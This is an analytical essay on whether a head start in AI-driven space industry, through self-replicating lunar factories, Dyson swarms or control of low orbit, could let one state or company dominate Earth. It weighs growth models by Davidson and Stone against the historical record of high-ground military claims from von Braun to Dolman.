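# Would a Head Start in Space Industry Let One State or Firm Dominate Earth?

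## What the claim is and what it requires

A head start in space industry is a period in which one state or company runs automated mines, factories and power stations beyond Earth and its rivals do not. Writers on advanced AI take the prospect seriously because machines that could do most human work on Earth could also do it on the Moon or in orbit, where there is no local workforce. Some company plans now include this kind of automation. In August 2026 Elon Musk, who heads the American rocket company SpaceX, described factories on the Moon staffed by robots. TNW's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* quotes him admitting that the idea "sounds totally nuts".

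Suppose a country lands a seed factory on the Moon, meaning a small initial set of machines that can make most of the parts for more machines from local material. Two years later, the machines have multiplied into a large space industry, and the country's nearest rival is only then landing its own first machines. The leader might be able to make the rival accept worse terms in a trade dispute or drop a claim on a neighbour's territory. The hardest demand to enforce would be that a nuclear-armed rival hand over its weapons and admit inspectors, and a leader that could enforce that could enforce nearly anything.

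### Dominance, and the AI behind it

The usual name for this extreme outcome is a "decisive strategic advantage", a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2014. It means a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the whole world. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, quotes Bostrom's wording that the advantages must be "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Because the domination must be complete, a country with the biggest economy, the best navy and the most satellites falls short if other states can still refuse its demands on the matters they care about most. The definition also concerns ability, so a state or firm could have the advantage without ever issuing a threat.

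Two more terms help explain how a space lead could grow so large. Transformative AI is AI that can do most human work, so that human labour no longer limits economic growth. An industrial explosion is a period in which automated factories and robots build more of themselves and physical output doubles far faster than in the past. In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. Davidson guesses that physical capital could double in about one year once AI can do both mental and manual work.

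As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, and they do a growing share of AI research. But no one yet runs a factory that builds the next factory without people.

The advantage a head start gives depends on the doubling time, which is the time an industry needs to double its own productive capacity. If leader and follower start at the same size and grow at the same steady rate, the leader's industry is larger by a factor of 2^(lead ÷ doubling time). With a doubling time of one year, a two-year lead gives a factor of four, which is large but familiar from ordinary great-power rivalry. With a doubling time of two months, the same lead gives a factor of about 4,000. The formula assumes that nothing runs short and that the follower learns nothing from the leader, and both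 assumptions are disputable.

### The six links

To get from machines on the Moon to command over governments on Earth, all of the following have to hold:

1. The space industry grows large by comparison with the economy on Earth, and not merely by comparison with today's satellites.
2. Its owner can bring its output to bear on Earth, as electricity, computing, materials or weapons.
3. That output defeats or bypasses nuclear deterrence, the threat of retaliation that lets a nuclear-armed state refuse demands.
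4. The industry survives attack, including attack by a rival with little left to lose.
5. Rivals cannot follow the leader into space soon enough to restore the balance.
6. Rivals do not stop the project early, while it is small and still depends on launch sites on the ground.

The requirements are listed in logical order, but the danger of early interference comes first in time, because a rival that expects to lose everything in year five has reason to act in year one.

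A chain like this is weaker than it seems on first reading. Someone who gave each link an 80% chance, assuming the earlier links hold, should give the whole chain about 26%. But a single cause could strengthen several links together. A very short doubling time would enlarge the industry, leave rivals fewer months to copy or attack it, and let the owner replace losses quickly. People who believe in very fast growth therefore tend to find the rest of the chain plausible, while people who doubt it have little reason to accept the later steps. A firm faces an extra obstacle because it operates under a government that can regulate or seize it.

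### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that a space lead would "matter" can mean different things. The strongest claim is that the lead *creates* dominance, meaning that a state that began as one great power among several becomes able to command the others because of what it built in space. This claim requires all six links to hold.

A more modest version of the claim is that a space lead makes an existing dominance *permanent*. In this version, the leader has already pulled far ahead on Earth through AI and the growth that follows from it. Forethought's essay gives an example in which each country claims space resources in proportion to its economy. A country with 60% of world output then claims 60% of the new resources, and the balance of power stays the same. But if a country has reached 90% because its technology is ahead, space can preserve its lead. Without space, it would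 eventually reach the limits of what technology can do, and the others would catch up. If it claims 90% of the solar system's resources first, its share no longer depends on being ahead in technology. Davidson thinks space could make a 60% country dominant only if the race for resources is winner-takes-all, and he leaves open whether it is.

The permanence claim thus depends mostly on growth and on the leader keeping what it has taken. It does not explain how the leader came to dominate, so an argument that space would make a hierarchy permanent is not evidence that space would create one.

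The weakest reading is that a space lead adds *leverage*. The leader has something that others want or fear, so it gets its way more often, but rivals can still refuse. This already happens. Axios' *Global powers brace for space warfare* (January 2026) describes how US Space Command helped clear a path for the troops who entered a blacked-out Caracas to capture the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Satellites made that operation easier against a weak state without nuclear weapons, but they gave the United States no comparable freedom to act against Russia or China.

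### Orbits, speeds and the cost of leaving Earth

Low Earth orbit is the region up to about 2,000 km above the ground, where most satellites fly. Satellites there are close enough to photograph the surface in detail and relay data with little delay, but each one passes over any given place in minutes, so continuous coverage takes many of them. Geostationary orbit is at about 35,800 km, where a satellite circles once a day and appears to hang over one spot on the equator. The Moon is roughly ten times farther away, at about 384,000 km. Near-Earth asteroids circle the Sun on paths that come close to Earth's. A few take less fuel to reach than the lunar surface, but the trips can last many months and good departure dates are infrequent.

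Most of the difficulty in reaching orbit is gaining speed rather than height. A satellite stays up because it moves sideways so fast that, as it falls, the ground curves away beneath it. Near the surface, an object drops about five metres in its first second, and the Earth's surface curves away by five metres over about eight kilometres, so a low orbit requires a speed of roughly 8 km/s. The rocket must supply about 9.4 km/s in total, because it also has to overcome air resistance and gravity on the way up.

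The energy itself is cheap. A kilogram moving at 8 km/s carries about 9 kilowatt-hours, a dollar or two of household electricity. The expense comes from having to carry the propellant along, because the rocket must also accelerate the fuel that it will burn later. Engineers describe this with the rocket equation,

Δv = vₑ ln(m₀/m₁),

where Δv is the total change in speed, vₑ the speed of the exhaust, m₀ the mass at the start and m₁ the mass left at the end. With an exhaust speed of 3.5 km/s, typical of a good methane engine, a Δv of 9.4 km/s gives a mass ratio of nearly 15. For every tonne that arrives, counting the rocket's own structure, almost 14 tonnes of propellant have to burn. Rockets improve on this by dropping empty stages, but the cargo remains a few per cent of what stood on the pad. For most of the space age operators then threw the vehicle away after one flight.

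The same equation explains the interest in lunar material. An object escapes the Moon's gravity at 2.4 km/s, against 11.2 km/s for Earth's. Energy rises with the square of speed, so freeing a kilogram from the Moon takes about a twentieth as much energy. Delivery to geostationary orbit needs a Δv of around 4 km/s from the lunar surface and more than 13 km/s from Earth's. With the methane engine above, each tonne delivered takes about two tonnes of propellant from the Moon and more than forty from Earth. The Moon also has almost no air, so an electric track could launch cargo off the surface without a rocket. SpaceX intends to build such a track, and "lunar mass driver" is a defined term in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus for its stock-market listing.

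Lunar soil is rich in oxygen, silicon and metals, enough for solar panels and structural parts. But lifting material cheaply off the Moon is useless until machines there can dig, refine and load it, and the first machines must all come from Earth at full cost. The saving starts when machines on the Moon make most of their own replacements, so the first link depends far more on the seed factory than on rockets.

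### The starting position in late 2026

*Satellite statistics* (Jonathan's Space Pages, 2026), a count kept by the astronomer Jonathan McDowell, lists 17,316 active satellites on 26 November 2026. About 94% are in low Earth orbit. Nearly two thirds of the total, 11,177, belong to Starlink, SpaceX's internet network. The active satellites have a combined mass of about 11,640 tonnes, and the world produces that much steel in three or four minutes.

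The world launches a few thousand tonnes into orbit each year. On the August 2026 earnings call of SpaceX (2026), Musk said the company's Falcon rockets launch roughly 2,500 tons a year and the rest of the world around 300. These are round numbers from an interested party, and the first looks high, since SpaceX reported 78 launches and 1,041 tons for the first half of 2026 on the same call, a pace of about 2,100 tons a year. SpaceX still clearly leads, and it reports in its prospectus that it has launched more than 80% of the world's mass to orbit in every year since 2023.

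That leaves less than a fifth for China, Europe, Russia, India and all other American launch firms combined, or only about a tenth on Musk's figures. China's share by mass must be smaller still. Within the United States, the investment-research firm Sacra credits SpaceX with roughly 85% of orbital launches in 2025, and Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026) credits it with 11 of that year's 12 medium and heavy national-security missions. Most of what SpaceX launches is its own Starlink satellites, so these shares overstate its share of launches for paying customers. But they are about right as a measure of who could launch an industry into space in the near future. Harrison and Garretson, who advocate heavier American investment in space, warn in *Space is becoming an industrial economy* (2026) that China is catching up quickly on reusable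 rockets.

Launch prices have fallen a long way, although published figures lag behind current prices. SpaceX, citing NASA, gives a historical average of $18,500 per kilogram and about $2,700 for the first Falcon 9 of 2010. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Space governance*, puts the larger Falcon Heavy below $1,500, against roughly $50,000 for the Space Shuttle. These figures are for low Earth orbit. Delivering a kilogram to the Moon costs several times more.

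The next fall in price depends on Starship, a much larger SpaceX rocket whose two stages should both be reusable. The current version should carry 100 tonnes. It first reached orbit on 28 September 2026 and released satellites there (Wall, 2026, *Wow! Watch SpaceX's Starship megarocket deploy satellites into orbit for 1st time*). On its second orbital flight, in mid-November, it released 26 more satellites, circled the Earth 14 times and was caught by the arms of its launch tower, the first catch of a Starship returning from space. That flight's booster exploded shortly after lift-off, though SpaceX had caught boosters three times before (Dunn, 2026, *SpaceX’s Starship returns from orbit and is captured by launch pad arms*).

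SpaceX has recovered both halves of the rocket, but never on the same flight. In its prospectus, it aims to cut costs by 99% from the historical average, which would mean $185 per kilogram or less, while 80,000 Hours reports a target of around $10. On the August call, Musk spoke of launching more than a million tons a year, and eventually perhaps ten million. At 100 tonnes a flight, one million would take 10,000 launches a year, or about 27 a day.

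Manufacturing in space has barely begun. Harrison and Garretson, who have every reason to emphasize its progress, can point to early-stage contracts for the American firms Redwire, Varda and Axiom, and to Chinese prototypes of inflatable lunar factories. Industry based on material from the Moon or an asteroid does not exist. On Mars, a NASA instrument made only 122 grams of oxygen from the local air between 2021 and 2023. The money in orbit comes from information. In the second quarter of 2026, SpaceX took in $4.3 billion from its connectivity business, chiefly Starlink, and less than $1 billion from its launch and spacecraft business. People on Earth built almost everything now in orbit, and a state or firm that wanted a self-expanding industry in space would first have to launch machines from Earth.

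## The case that growth in space outruns Earth

The fullest economic case for a decisive lead is Davidson's essay for Forethought, which is mostly about the economy on Earth. Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could end up producing nearly everything the world produces without attacking anyone. He calls his conclusions "lightly held" and leaves out the possibility that other countries would intervene by force. He argues partly from how an automated economy would grow and partly from the amount of unowned energy beyond Earth.

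### When bigger economies grow faster

When two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative size does not change. If the American economy is eight times the British one and both grow at 3% a year, it will still be eight times as large in a century. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do all the work, because a country could then turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output, and its growth rate would keep rising. He calls this superexponential growth. He notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth that much.

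His illustration uses a hyperbolic curve,

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. The curve solves the equation dY/dt = kY², in which the growth rate is kY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose one country grows at 3% a year today and another, half its size, at 1.5%. After 30 years the larger country has grown tenfold and is 11 times the size of the smaller one. After 33 years it has grown a hundredfold and is 101 times the size. A few months later the formula gives infinite output, so no real economy could follow the curve to its end. At most it describes a period of acceleration.

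In a footnote to the Forethought essay, Davidson also converts the leader's advantage into years. If the leader's economy is 50% bigger than its rival's and both grow at 3%, the leader is about 14 years ahead. If the rival follows the same path 14 years late, and output eventually doubles every two years, the leader will be seven doublings ahead. Its economy will then be 128 times as large as its rival's and produce more than 99% of their combined output.

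Trade weakens the argument because countries that trade freely grow together, and their growth rate rises with the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off while everyone else went on trading, the rest of the world would outgrow it. Davidson doubts that it could bargain its way to a majority either, since its share of world output would shrink towards zero without a deal, leaving it in no position to demand good terms. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Above that threshold, it can pull ahead without trading with the others, which gives it a strong bargaining position if it does choose to trade.

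Davidson thinks a leader in AI could reach the threshold. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio between them would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States 73% of the total. The same rise would take China's ratio from 1:4 to 8:4, or two thirds of the total. But Britain is a loose precedent, because it started from a small share and never came near half of world output. Together, the United States and its allies already produce more than half.

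A majority bloc would still depend on outsiders for some goods, such as advanced chips, whose supply chain spans many countries. Davidson supposes that a sudden break in trade might cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. An economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months, so he thinks an ambitious leader might accept the loss. A bloc might also split. If 51 of 100 equal partners outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25, and partners who foresee this may refuse to begin. A single country faces less of this risk because its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away. Davidson's main doubt is about technological diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods to others, which he thinks only a large, well-coordinated effort could prevent.

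A firm would have to grow much more. Davidson values the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. He imagines a company that has acquired $1 trillion of it and has nine months before competitors match its AI. To overtake everyone else in that time, the company would have to double its capital every month, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. He first thought growth that fast was unlikely so soon after the arrival of human-level AI. He later found it more plausible because he came to think the company would by then have much stronger AI than he had assumed.

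Davidson and a critic disagreed about the same question of speed in the online discussion of the Forethought essay. The critic, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, argued that a six-month lead might be enough for China, or perhaps even Israel, to outgrow the world. Davidson agreed that a country could do so if it gained more than half of all useful physical capital within those six months, but he was unsure whether capital would double in under three months so early on. If nobody else grows in the meantime, a country with a quarter of the world's capital passes half within two doublings, so doubling every three months is fast enough. A country with 1% needs nearly seven doublings, or about one every four weeks.

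### Taking the Sun's energy

Davidson's other argument does require leaving Earth. The planet catches only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, so whoever collected the rest would have vastly more energy than everyone on Earth combined. Forethought's essay *How to Make the Future Better* describes the gain as a billionfold and argues that it could let one country or company dominate the others without military action. The extra energy would also raise the level at which growth finally stops. According to the same essay, an agreement to leave space resources alone in the near term could lower that level by roughly nine orders of magnitude.

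Davidson is more cautious about how this growth would affect the balance of power. If countries claim space in proportion to their output, a lead won on Earth becomes permanent but no country gains a new one, so only a winner-takes-all race could create dominance. If a country with 60% of world output seemed about to take everything, the others would have good reason to insist on a share. It might persuade them to stand aside if it could credibly promise to respect their sovereignty.

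SpaceX's share of launches already far exceeds the American share of the world economy, so the convenient assumption that claims in space will be proportional to output may not hold. In a November 2026 podcast in Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*, Davidson and Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, discussed how the American share of launch capacity could reach about 99% once Starship is flying. They also discussed the advantages of being first to industrialise the solar system, including scarce orbital slots, more chances to improve designs by trial and error, and the use of material that doesn't have to be launched from Earth. They asked whether a lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on the ground. If it could, a lead in space would do more than preserve the existing order. But a lead in rockets is still some way from a lead in mines and factories, and only mines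 and factories would multiply by themselves.

### What a head start is worth

Timing could skew the shares further. The rule that a lead of L years and a doubling time of D years make the leader 2^(L/D) times as large comes from comparing the two industries at the same moment. After t years the leader has grown from S₀ to S₀ × 2^(t/D), while a rival that began L years later, with the same starting size and doubling time, has reached S₀ × 2^((t−L)/D). Dividing the leader's size by the follower's gives

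2^(t/D) ÷ 2^((t−L)/D) = 2^(L/D).

A state or firm with a one-year lead is twice as large as its rival if industry doubles every year and 4,096 times as large if it doubles every month.

Because t drops out, the ratio stays the same while both industries grow at that pace. The absolute gap widens every month, but the follower remains at half the leader's size, or at 1/4,096 of it. The ratio widens only if growth accelerates, as on Davidson's hyperbolic curve.

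Even a constant ratio between the two industries can lead to a permanent division of the solar system. Suppose both draw on the same limited stock of sunlight and asteroids, and each keeps what it takes. When the stock runs out, a country with a one-year lead will hold two thirds of it if the industries doubled every year, and 99.98% if they doubled every month. This result doesn't depend on the two countries' shares of output on Earth. Very fast doubling would therefore produce the winner-takes-all race that Davidson leaves open, while doubling once a year would give something closer to an ordinary lead.

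The rule is sensitive to its assumption that both sides have equal technology. If the leader's industry doubles every 12 months and the follower's every 10, the follower erases a one-year lead six years after the leader began. A somewhat better machine can therefore be worth more than an early start, provided there is still something left to claim. A long gap is also least likely when growth is fast, which is when it would matter most. If industry doubled every month, any state with the necessary machines would know how far behind a year's delay would leave it and would hurry to start.

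### Stone's race for a Dyson swarm

Jordan Stone, who writes on the governance of space, divides the contest for humanity's long-term future into three stages. The first is on Earth, where one actor might win through the most powerful AI or through machines that copy themselves. If nobody does, the contest moves to the solar system, where actors compete to control the Sun's energy through a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The last stage is the galaxy. Stone guesses that the outcome is about 70% determined on Earth, 30% in the solar system, and almost not at all in the galaxy. He also guesses that work on a swarm could start between 2035 and 2060.

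Stone's sense of the pace comes largely from *Eternity in six hours*, in which Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) asked whether a civilisation could spread to other galaxies. The launches would need a very large amount of energy, so they proposed taking Mercury apart to build solar collectors. One square kilometre of solar panels on the surface would first power machines that throw rock into space. Factories there would turn the rock into collectors, which would beam energy back to Mercury so that the machines could throw more. In their model the planet is gone after 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass leaves in the last four years. Stone puts that share at 99%.

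That share is about right on Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions. A square metre of collector at Mercury's distance from the Sun receives about 9 kilowatts. They assume that a third of this reaches Mercury as usable power and that a tenth of that power goes into lifting material, which leaves roughly 300 watts for lifting. Lifting a kilogram off the planet takes about 9 megajoules, so each square metre of collector lifts about a tonne a year. Half of that is suitable for new collectors, which need a little under 4 kilograms per square metre, so it is enough for about 135 more square metres every year.

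The new collectors take five years to process and put in place, so the yearly growth rate r has to satisfy r = 135e^(−5r). This gives r ≈ 0.98, or one doubling about every eight and a half months. The doubling time is much shorter than the five-year delay because each collector makes it possible to build many more. About 98% of the mining happens in the last four years, during which the number of collectors doubles between five and six times.

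Growth by doubling makes the early stages look deceptively small. A swarm that is 0.1% complete is only ten doublings from being finished, so on this schedule the builder reaches 0.1% in about the 24th year and finishes seven years later. For most of the project, a rival would see a small mining operation or nothing at all.

Stone also estimates what a late starter would have to spend. After four years of this feedback between collectors and mining, the leader has about 80 times its original collector area, and after five years about 150 times. A rival that wanted to catch up at once would have to spend that many times the leader's original investment. If the leader began with $500 million, a figure Stone uses only as an example, the rival would need $40 billion after four years and $75 billion after five. Stone adds that the rival might not be able to build and launch that much hardware.

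A great power could afford $40 billion, a small fraction of what the United States spends on defence each year. But if the leader kept growing 80-fold every four years, catching up would cost $3.2 trillion after eight years and $256 trillion after twelve, more than twice the world's annual output. The rival could more cheaply spend its own $500 million, start its own feedback loop and stay four years behind. It would then have one eightieth as many collectors as the leader, and whether it could accept that depends on what the leader can do with its much larger share.

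All these figures assume machines that can already mine, refine and build with no human help. Armstrong and Sandberg expected such machines at some point "over the next few millennia", and wrote to show what physics allows rather than to forecast a date. There is little evidence that industry could double in weeks or months. Fruit fly populations can double in days, which proves that physical things can multiply very fast, but Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* calls such comparisons weak evidence about AI on their own. It gives more weight to detailed engineering pathways, and cites Armstrong and Sandberg's work as a striking example. Their pathway for Mercury is specific about energy and mass but includes little about the design of the seed factory, which everything else depends on.

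Stone says that even 0.1% of a Dyson swarm would generate 700 million times more energy than Earth, a figure that needs correcting, or at least explaining. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so 0.1% is 3.8 × 10²³ watts. Centauri Dreams' *How Far Can Civilization Go?* (2021) puts average human power use at 2,300 watts a person in 2015, which for 8.2 billion people comes to about 1.9 × 10¹³ watts. On these numbers, 0.1% of the swarm would generate about 20 billion times as much power as people use, nearly 30 times Stone's figure.

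The two figures may measure different things. Armstrong and Sandberg's efficiencies, a third for conversion and a tenth for lifting, multiply to one thirtieth, and a thirtieth of 20 billion is close to 700 million. Stone may have counted only the power left for lifting material and compared that with human energy use. "Earth" cannot here mean the sunlight that falls on the planet, because 0.1% of the Sun's output is only about two million times that. A factor of 30 is about five doublings, or three and a half years at the pace of the Mercury scheme, so Stone's argument holds with either figure.

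Earth receives about 9,000 times as much energy from sunlight as humans now use, so energy use could double about thirteen times before reaching that limit. If growth accelerates as Davidson describes, one country could outgrow the others within those thirteen doublings, and a Dyson swarm would then only make its lead permanent.

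## The case that orbit gives military command of Earth

The military argument is older than the economic one, and it depends on where a leader builds in space rather than how much, because whoever occupies orbit is above everyone else. Soldiers, politicians and engineers have claimed since the early 1950s that this "high ground" would give command of the Earth, but they have disagreed about how.

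### A claim older than the first satellite

Wernher von Braun (1952), the German engineer behind the V-2 missile, brought the idea to a mass audience in *Crossing the Last Frontier*, an article for the American magazine *Collier's*. He proposed a crewed station about 1,700 km up, in an orbit over both poles, so that it would pass over every country as the Earth turned. The crew would watch the ground through telescopes. According to Astronomy's *Nukes on the Moon* (2022), von Braun also wanted to arm such stations with nuclear weapons. Astronomy also quotes the editors of *Collier's*, who warned that a ruthless enemy with a station could "subjugate the peoples of the world". They added that the first nation to build a station could stop anyone else from building one.

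The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. On 7 January 1958 Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic majority leader in the US Senate, told his party colleagues that the race to control outer space mattered more than the race to build ballistic missiles. *Sputnik and the Race for Space*, a chapter on President Eisenhower's response, quotes him promising the winners "total control over the earth". Billman's *The Inherent Limitations of Spacepower* quotes Johnson's best-known version of the claim: "Control of space means control of the world".

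Johnson's examples no longer seem plausible. He thought whoever controlled space could cause droughts and floods and divert the Gulf Stream. He also had a political motive. The Space Review describes a memo in which his aide George Reedy urged him to take up the issue, partly because it would be very good politics for the Democrats.

Three weeks later Homer Boushey, an Air Force brigadier general, warned the Aero Club of Washington about a Soviet seizure of the Moon, according to *"He Who Controls the Moon Controls the Earth" (1958)* (2015). Boushey wanted an American base there, and Task & Purpose quotes him calling the Moon "a retaliation base of unequaled advantage". He reasoned that missiles would take about two days to reach the Moon. If the Soviet Union fired at the base first, the United States would have two days' warning of an attack on its cities, and if it fired at the cities first,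 the base would survive to destroy the Soviet Union.

Boushey was describing a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. This ability protects its owner but doesn't give it command over anyone else. The US Navy achieved it on Earth in 1960, when its first Polaris missile submarine went on patrol.

Daniel Graham, a retired general who had run the Defense Intelligence Agency, revived the high-ground argument in 1982 with *High Frontier*. He argued that nations that moved early into a new arena, such as the open ocean, had repeatedly gained an advantage over those that stayed behind. A year before President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, Graham proposed 432 satellites carrying small rockets to hit Soviet missiles in flight. Unlike von Braun's station, which would have threatened the ground, these satellites would have protected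 the United States from retaliation. Graham's plan is therefore more relevant to a state that wants to make demands of a nuclear power.

Officials have recently claimed less than Johnson did. In 2025 the US Space Force published *Space Warfighting*, a framework for its planners. It defines space superiority as enough control for American forces to operate when and where they choose while denying the same freedom to an enemy. President Trump titled an executive order that December *Ensuring American Space Superiority*. *Embracing orbital warfare*, from the Council on Geostrategy, a British think tank, proposes a definition of orbital warfare that covers fights between spacecraft but excludes strikes on the ground.

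China's 2015 defence white paper called outer space a commanding height in strategic competition. In May 2025 Trump set out Golden Dome, a missile-defence plan that includes interceptors in orbit, and China's foreign ministry replied that the plan would raise the risk of turning space into a war zone. Both governments expect space to matter greatly in a war between them, but that is a much weaker belief than thinking that whoever controls space would rule the world.

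### Seeing, striking and controlling passage

The phrase "high ground" covers at least three advantages, one of which is the view of Earth from orbit. In *Space Control and National Security* (1958), General Thomas White, then the Air Force's chief of staff, compared control of space with control of the seas and the air, and expected "eyes in outer space" to report every military movement on the Earth's surface. A state that can see its rival's ships, armies and missile launchers can use its own weapons far better, but it still needs those weapons.

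Height also helps in a fight. Everett Dolman's *Astropolitik* (2002), the fullest statement of the high-ground view, takes this point from the writer G. Harry Stine. A weapon gains speed when fired down towards a planet and loses it when fired upwards, and a higher spacecraft has more time to see an attack coming and move. Stine was describing combat between spacecraft. Height matters less for attacking targets on the ground, because a state with long-range missiles can already destroy a distant city in about half an hour.

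The third advantage is control of access to space. A state that could decide who may launch would also decide who may have satellites, mines or factories beyond Earth, which could make a lead in space industry permanent. This control would not directly constrain a rival that stayed on Earth and kept its nuclear weapons, although an army that relies on satellites would be much weaker without them.

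### How Dolman gets from low orbit to the whole Earth

Dolman taught at the US Air Force's School of Advanced Air and Space Studies. He builds his argument on two older theories about geography and power. He starts by assuming that space holds so much material and energy that any state that effectively controlled it could dictate the fate of every government on Earth.

Dolman takes the pattern from Halford Mackinder, a British geographer who argued in 1919 that whoever ruled Eastern Europe would command the Eurasian interior and, through it, the world. In Dolman's version, the solar system beyond the Moon replaces the Eurasian interior as the great store of resources, and the region from the lowest orbits to geostationary altitude replaces Eastern Europe as the gateway to it.

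The American naval officer Alfred Thayer Mahan observed that a navy could dominate the oceans by holding a few narrow places, such as Gibraltar, that ships had to pass. Dolman sees a parallel in space, where he expects the expense of fuel to keep traffic to a few economical paths. Every trip from Earth must first cross low Earth orbit, and getting there takes more than twice the change in speed needed to continue to lunar orbit.

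Dolman therefore treats low orbit as the most important chokepoint. He sums up his theory in a slogan modelled on Mackinder's. It starts with "Who controls low-earth orbit controls near-Earth space" and ends by linking that control to the destiny of humankind. His critics Havercroft and Duvall quote the slogan at the head of their chapter, *Critical astropolitics*.

Dolman (2012), in *New Frontiers, Old Realities*, explains how one power could hold this chokepoint against later arrivals. He distinguishes controlling a domain, which means being able to use it, from contesting it, which means only stopping others from using it. A missile launched from the ground can contest orbit, as China showed in 2007 by destroying one of its own satellites. Only forces in orbit can control it, so Dolman wants armed American satellites in low orbit before anyone else has them. They would destroy anti-satellite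 weapons on the ground and block any rival's attempt to place military equipment in space.

A challenger would need years and hundreds of billions of dollars to build anything comparable, and the holder could stop its first efforts while they were still small. Dolman concludes that most states, perhaps all, would not try. They might even come to accept US control if the United States let peaceful traffic through, as the British navy did in the nineteenth century. His book went further, recommending in a passage quoted by The Space Review that the United States withdraw from the existing legal regime, chiefly the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, and seize military control of low Earth orbit.

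The argument is strongest on rivals that reach orbit late. A rival's space force would be weakest when it had only a few satellites, and a power already established in orbit could keep it at that stage indefinitely. This is the military counterpart to an economic head start, but it doesn't depend on very fast growth. A leader that could shoot down each new rival satellite would stay ahead even if its own industry took ten years to double.

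The steps before and after this one in the argument are weaker. The Soviet Union dominated Eastern Europe and ruled most of Mackinder's interior for more than forty years after 1945, but it never commanded the world. Low orbit also differs from Gibraltar. Satellites keep moving, and most of them are over the wrong place at any moment, so a blockade needs a great many. And a power that destroys anti-satellite weapons on Chinese or Russian soil has attacked a nuclear-armed state. The blockade would therefore depend on that state choosing not to retaliate, and control of orbit was supposed to remove that dependence.

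Dolman also concedes that space weapons have limits. He would pay for them by cutting ground troops, ships and aircraft, and he points out that lasers in orbit can't occupy territory. He argues that American hegemony would therefore last longer but an American global empire would become less likely, which he means to reassure other countries. But a power that can punish a nuclear-armed rival without being able to occupy or disarm it is in much the same position as the United States and Russia already are towards each other. Burris (2013), an Air Force major replying in the same journal, called the whole programme a "disquieting nostrum".

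### What Eisenhower's science advisers answered

The most influential reply to the high-ground claim came long before Dolman wrote. In November 1957, Eisenhower told Americans that satellites in themselves had no direct effect on the nation's security. On 26 March 1958, he published *Introduction to Outer Space*, a short pamphlet by the President's Science Advisory Committee. The committee found important military uses for satellites in communication, reconnaissance and weather forecasting, but was much less impressed by satellite bombers and bases on the Moon.

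The advisers explained that a bomb released from a satellite stays in orbit beside it instead of falling. Sending it straight down would take a rocket about as powerful as an intercontinental missile. A small push would bring it down gradually, but the crew would then have to release it from a moving platform halfway round the world from its target. They concluded that "the earth would appear to be, after all, the best weapons carrier".

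Lee DuBridge, the president of the California Institute of Technology, was blunter. A few days earlier, he had called it utter nonsense to regard the Moon as the ultimate base for firing at Earth (*Scientist Says Moon Strategy Is Nonsense* (1958)). The armed services kept planning anyway. Project Horizon, the US Army's design for a lunar outpost, would have needed 149 launches to build the outpost and another 64 in its first year. Eisenhower turned down the project, whose cost *Astronomy* puts at $6 billion, or more than $54 billion in today's money.

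The advisers were comparing one bomb on a satellite with one bomb on a missile, using the rockets of 1958. They wrote that each idea had to be judged on its merits, and that space vehicles might have important military uses that nobody could yet foresee.

### The Moon race and the wars since

The United States won the race to the Moon, where twelve Americans walked between July 1969 and December 1972. Losing that race did not stop the Soviet Union from building the larger force of land-based long-range missiles, or from invading Afghanistan in 1979. In May 1972, the two countries signed an agreement that froze this force at about 1,600 launchers for the Soviet Union and 1,054 for the United States.

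Satellites have affected wars more than astronauts have. Dolman dates the beginning of space warfare to the 1991 campaign against Iraq, in which satellite navigation guided American tanks across open desert and other satellites detected the launch of Iraqi Scud missiles. But detecting a launch did not prevent the next one. Coalition aircraft hunted the mobile Scud launchers for weeks, and the US Air Force's own survey of the war could not confirm that they had destroyed any. Dolman calls satellites "force multipliers", and in 1991 they supported a very large force, which took more than five weeks of bombing and a ground offensive to drive Iraq out of Kuwait.

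Satellites helped Ukraine, the weaker state, survive Russia's invasion. Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems on the first day, in February 2022, and Starlink soon gave Ukrainian units a replacement. Commercial satellite photographs had already exposed the Russian build-up. Ukraine still could not expel the Russian army, and Russia failed to take Kyiv despite having military satellites of its own. After three years of fighting, the front line still depended on infantry, artillery and short-range drones.

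The war also showed the power a private owner of satellites can have. In September 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea for a sea drone attack on the Russian fleet. His refusal mattered because Ukraine depended on his network, but he had no similar hold over Russia.

### What industry or a monopoly would change

Defenders of the high-ground argument can accept this record and reply that none of it tested their claim. The Apollo astronauts brought everything they used from Earth and left behind nothing that could produce more. Throughout the Cold War, each superpower let the other launch what it liked. As late as 2012, Dolman wrote that no state had tried to gain general control of any part of space. In 1991 the United States had far better satellites than Iraq, but only a modest number, and none carried weapons that could hit the ground.

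The reply is partly right. The advisers objected to orbital weapons partly because of the size of the rocket needed, which would matter much less to a state that made propellant from lunar soil. Project Horizon's 149 launches were not feasible in 1959, but SpaceX now launches about that many rockets in a year, although nearly all of them go no further than low orbit. The historical cases therefore count against the claim that reaching space first gives command of the Earth, but they are much weaker evidence about a state with factories in space and the only rockets allowed to fly.

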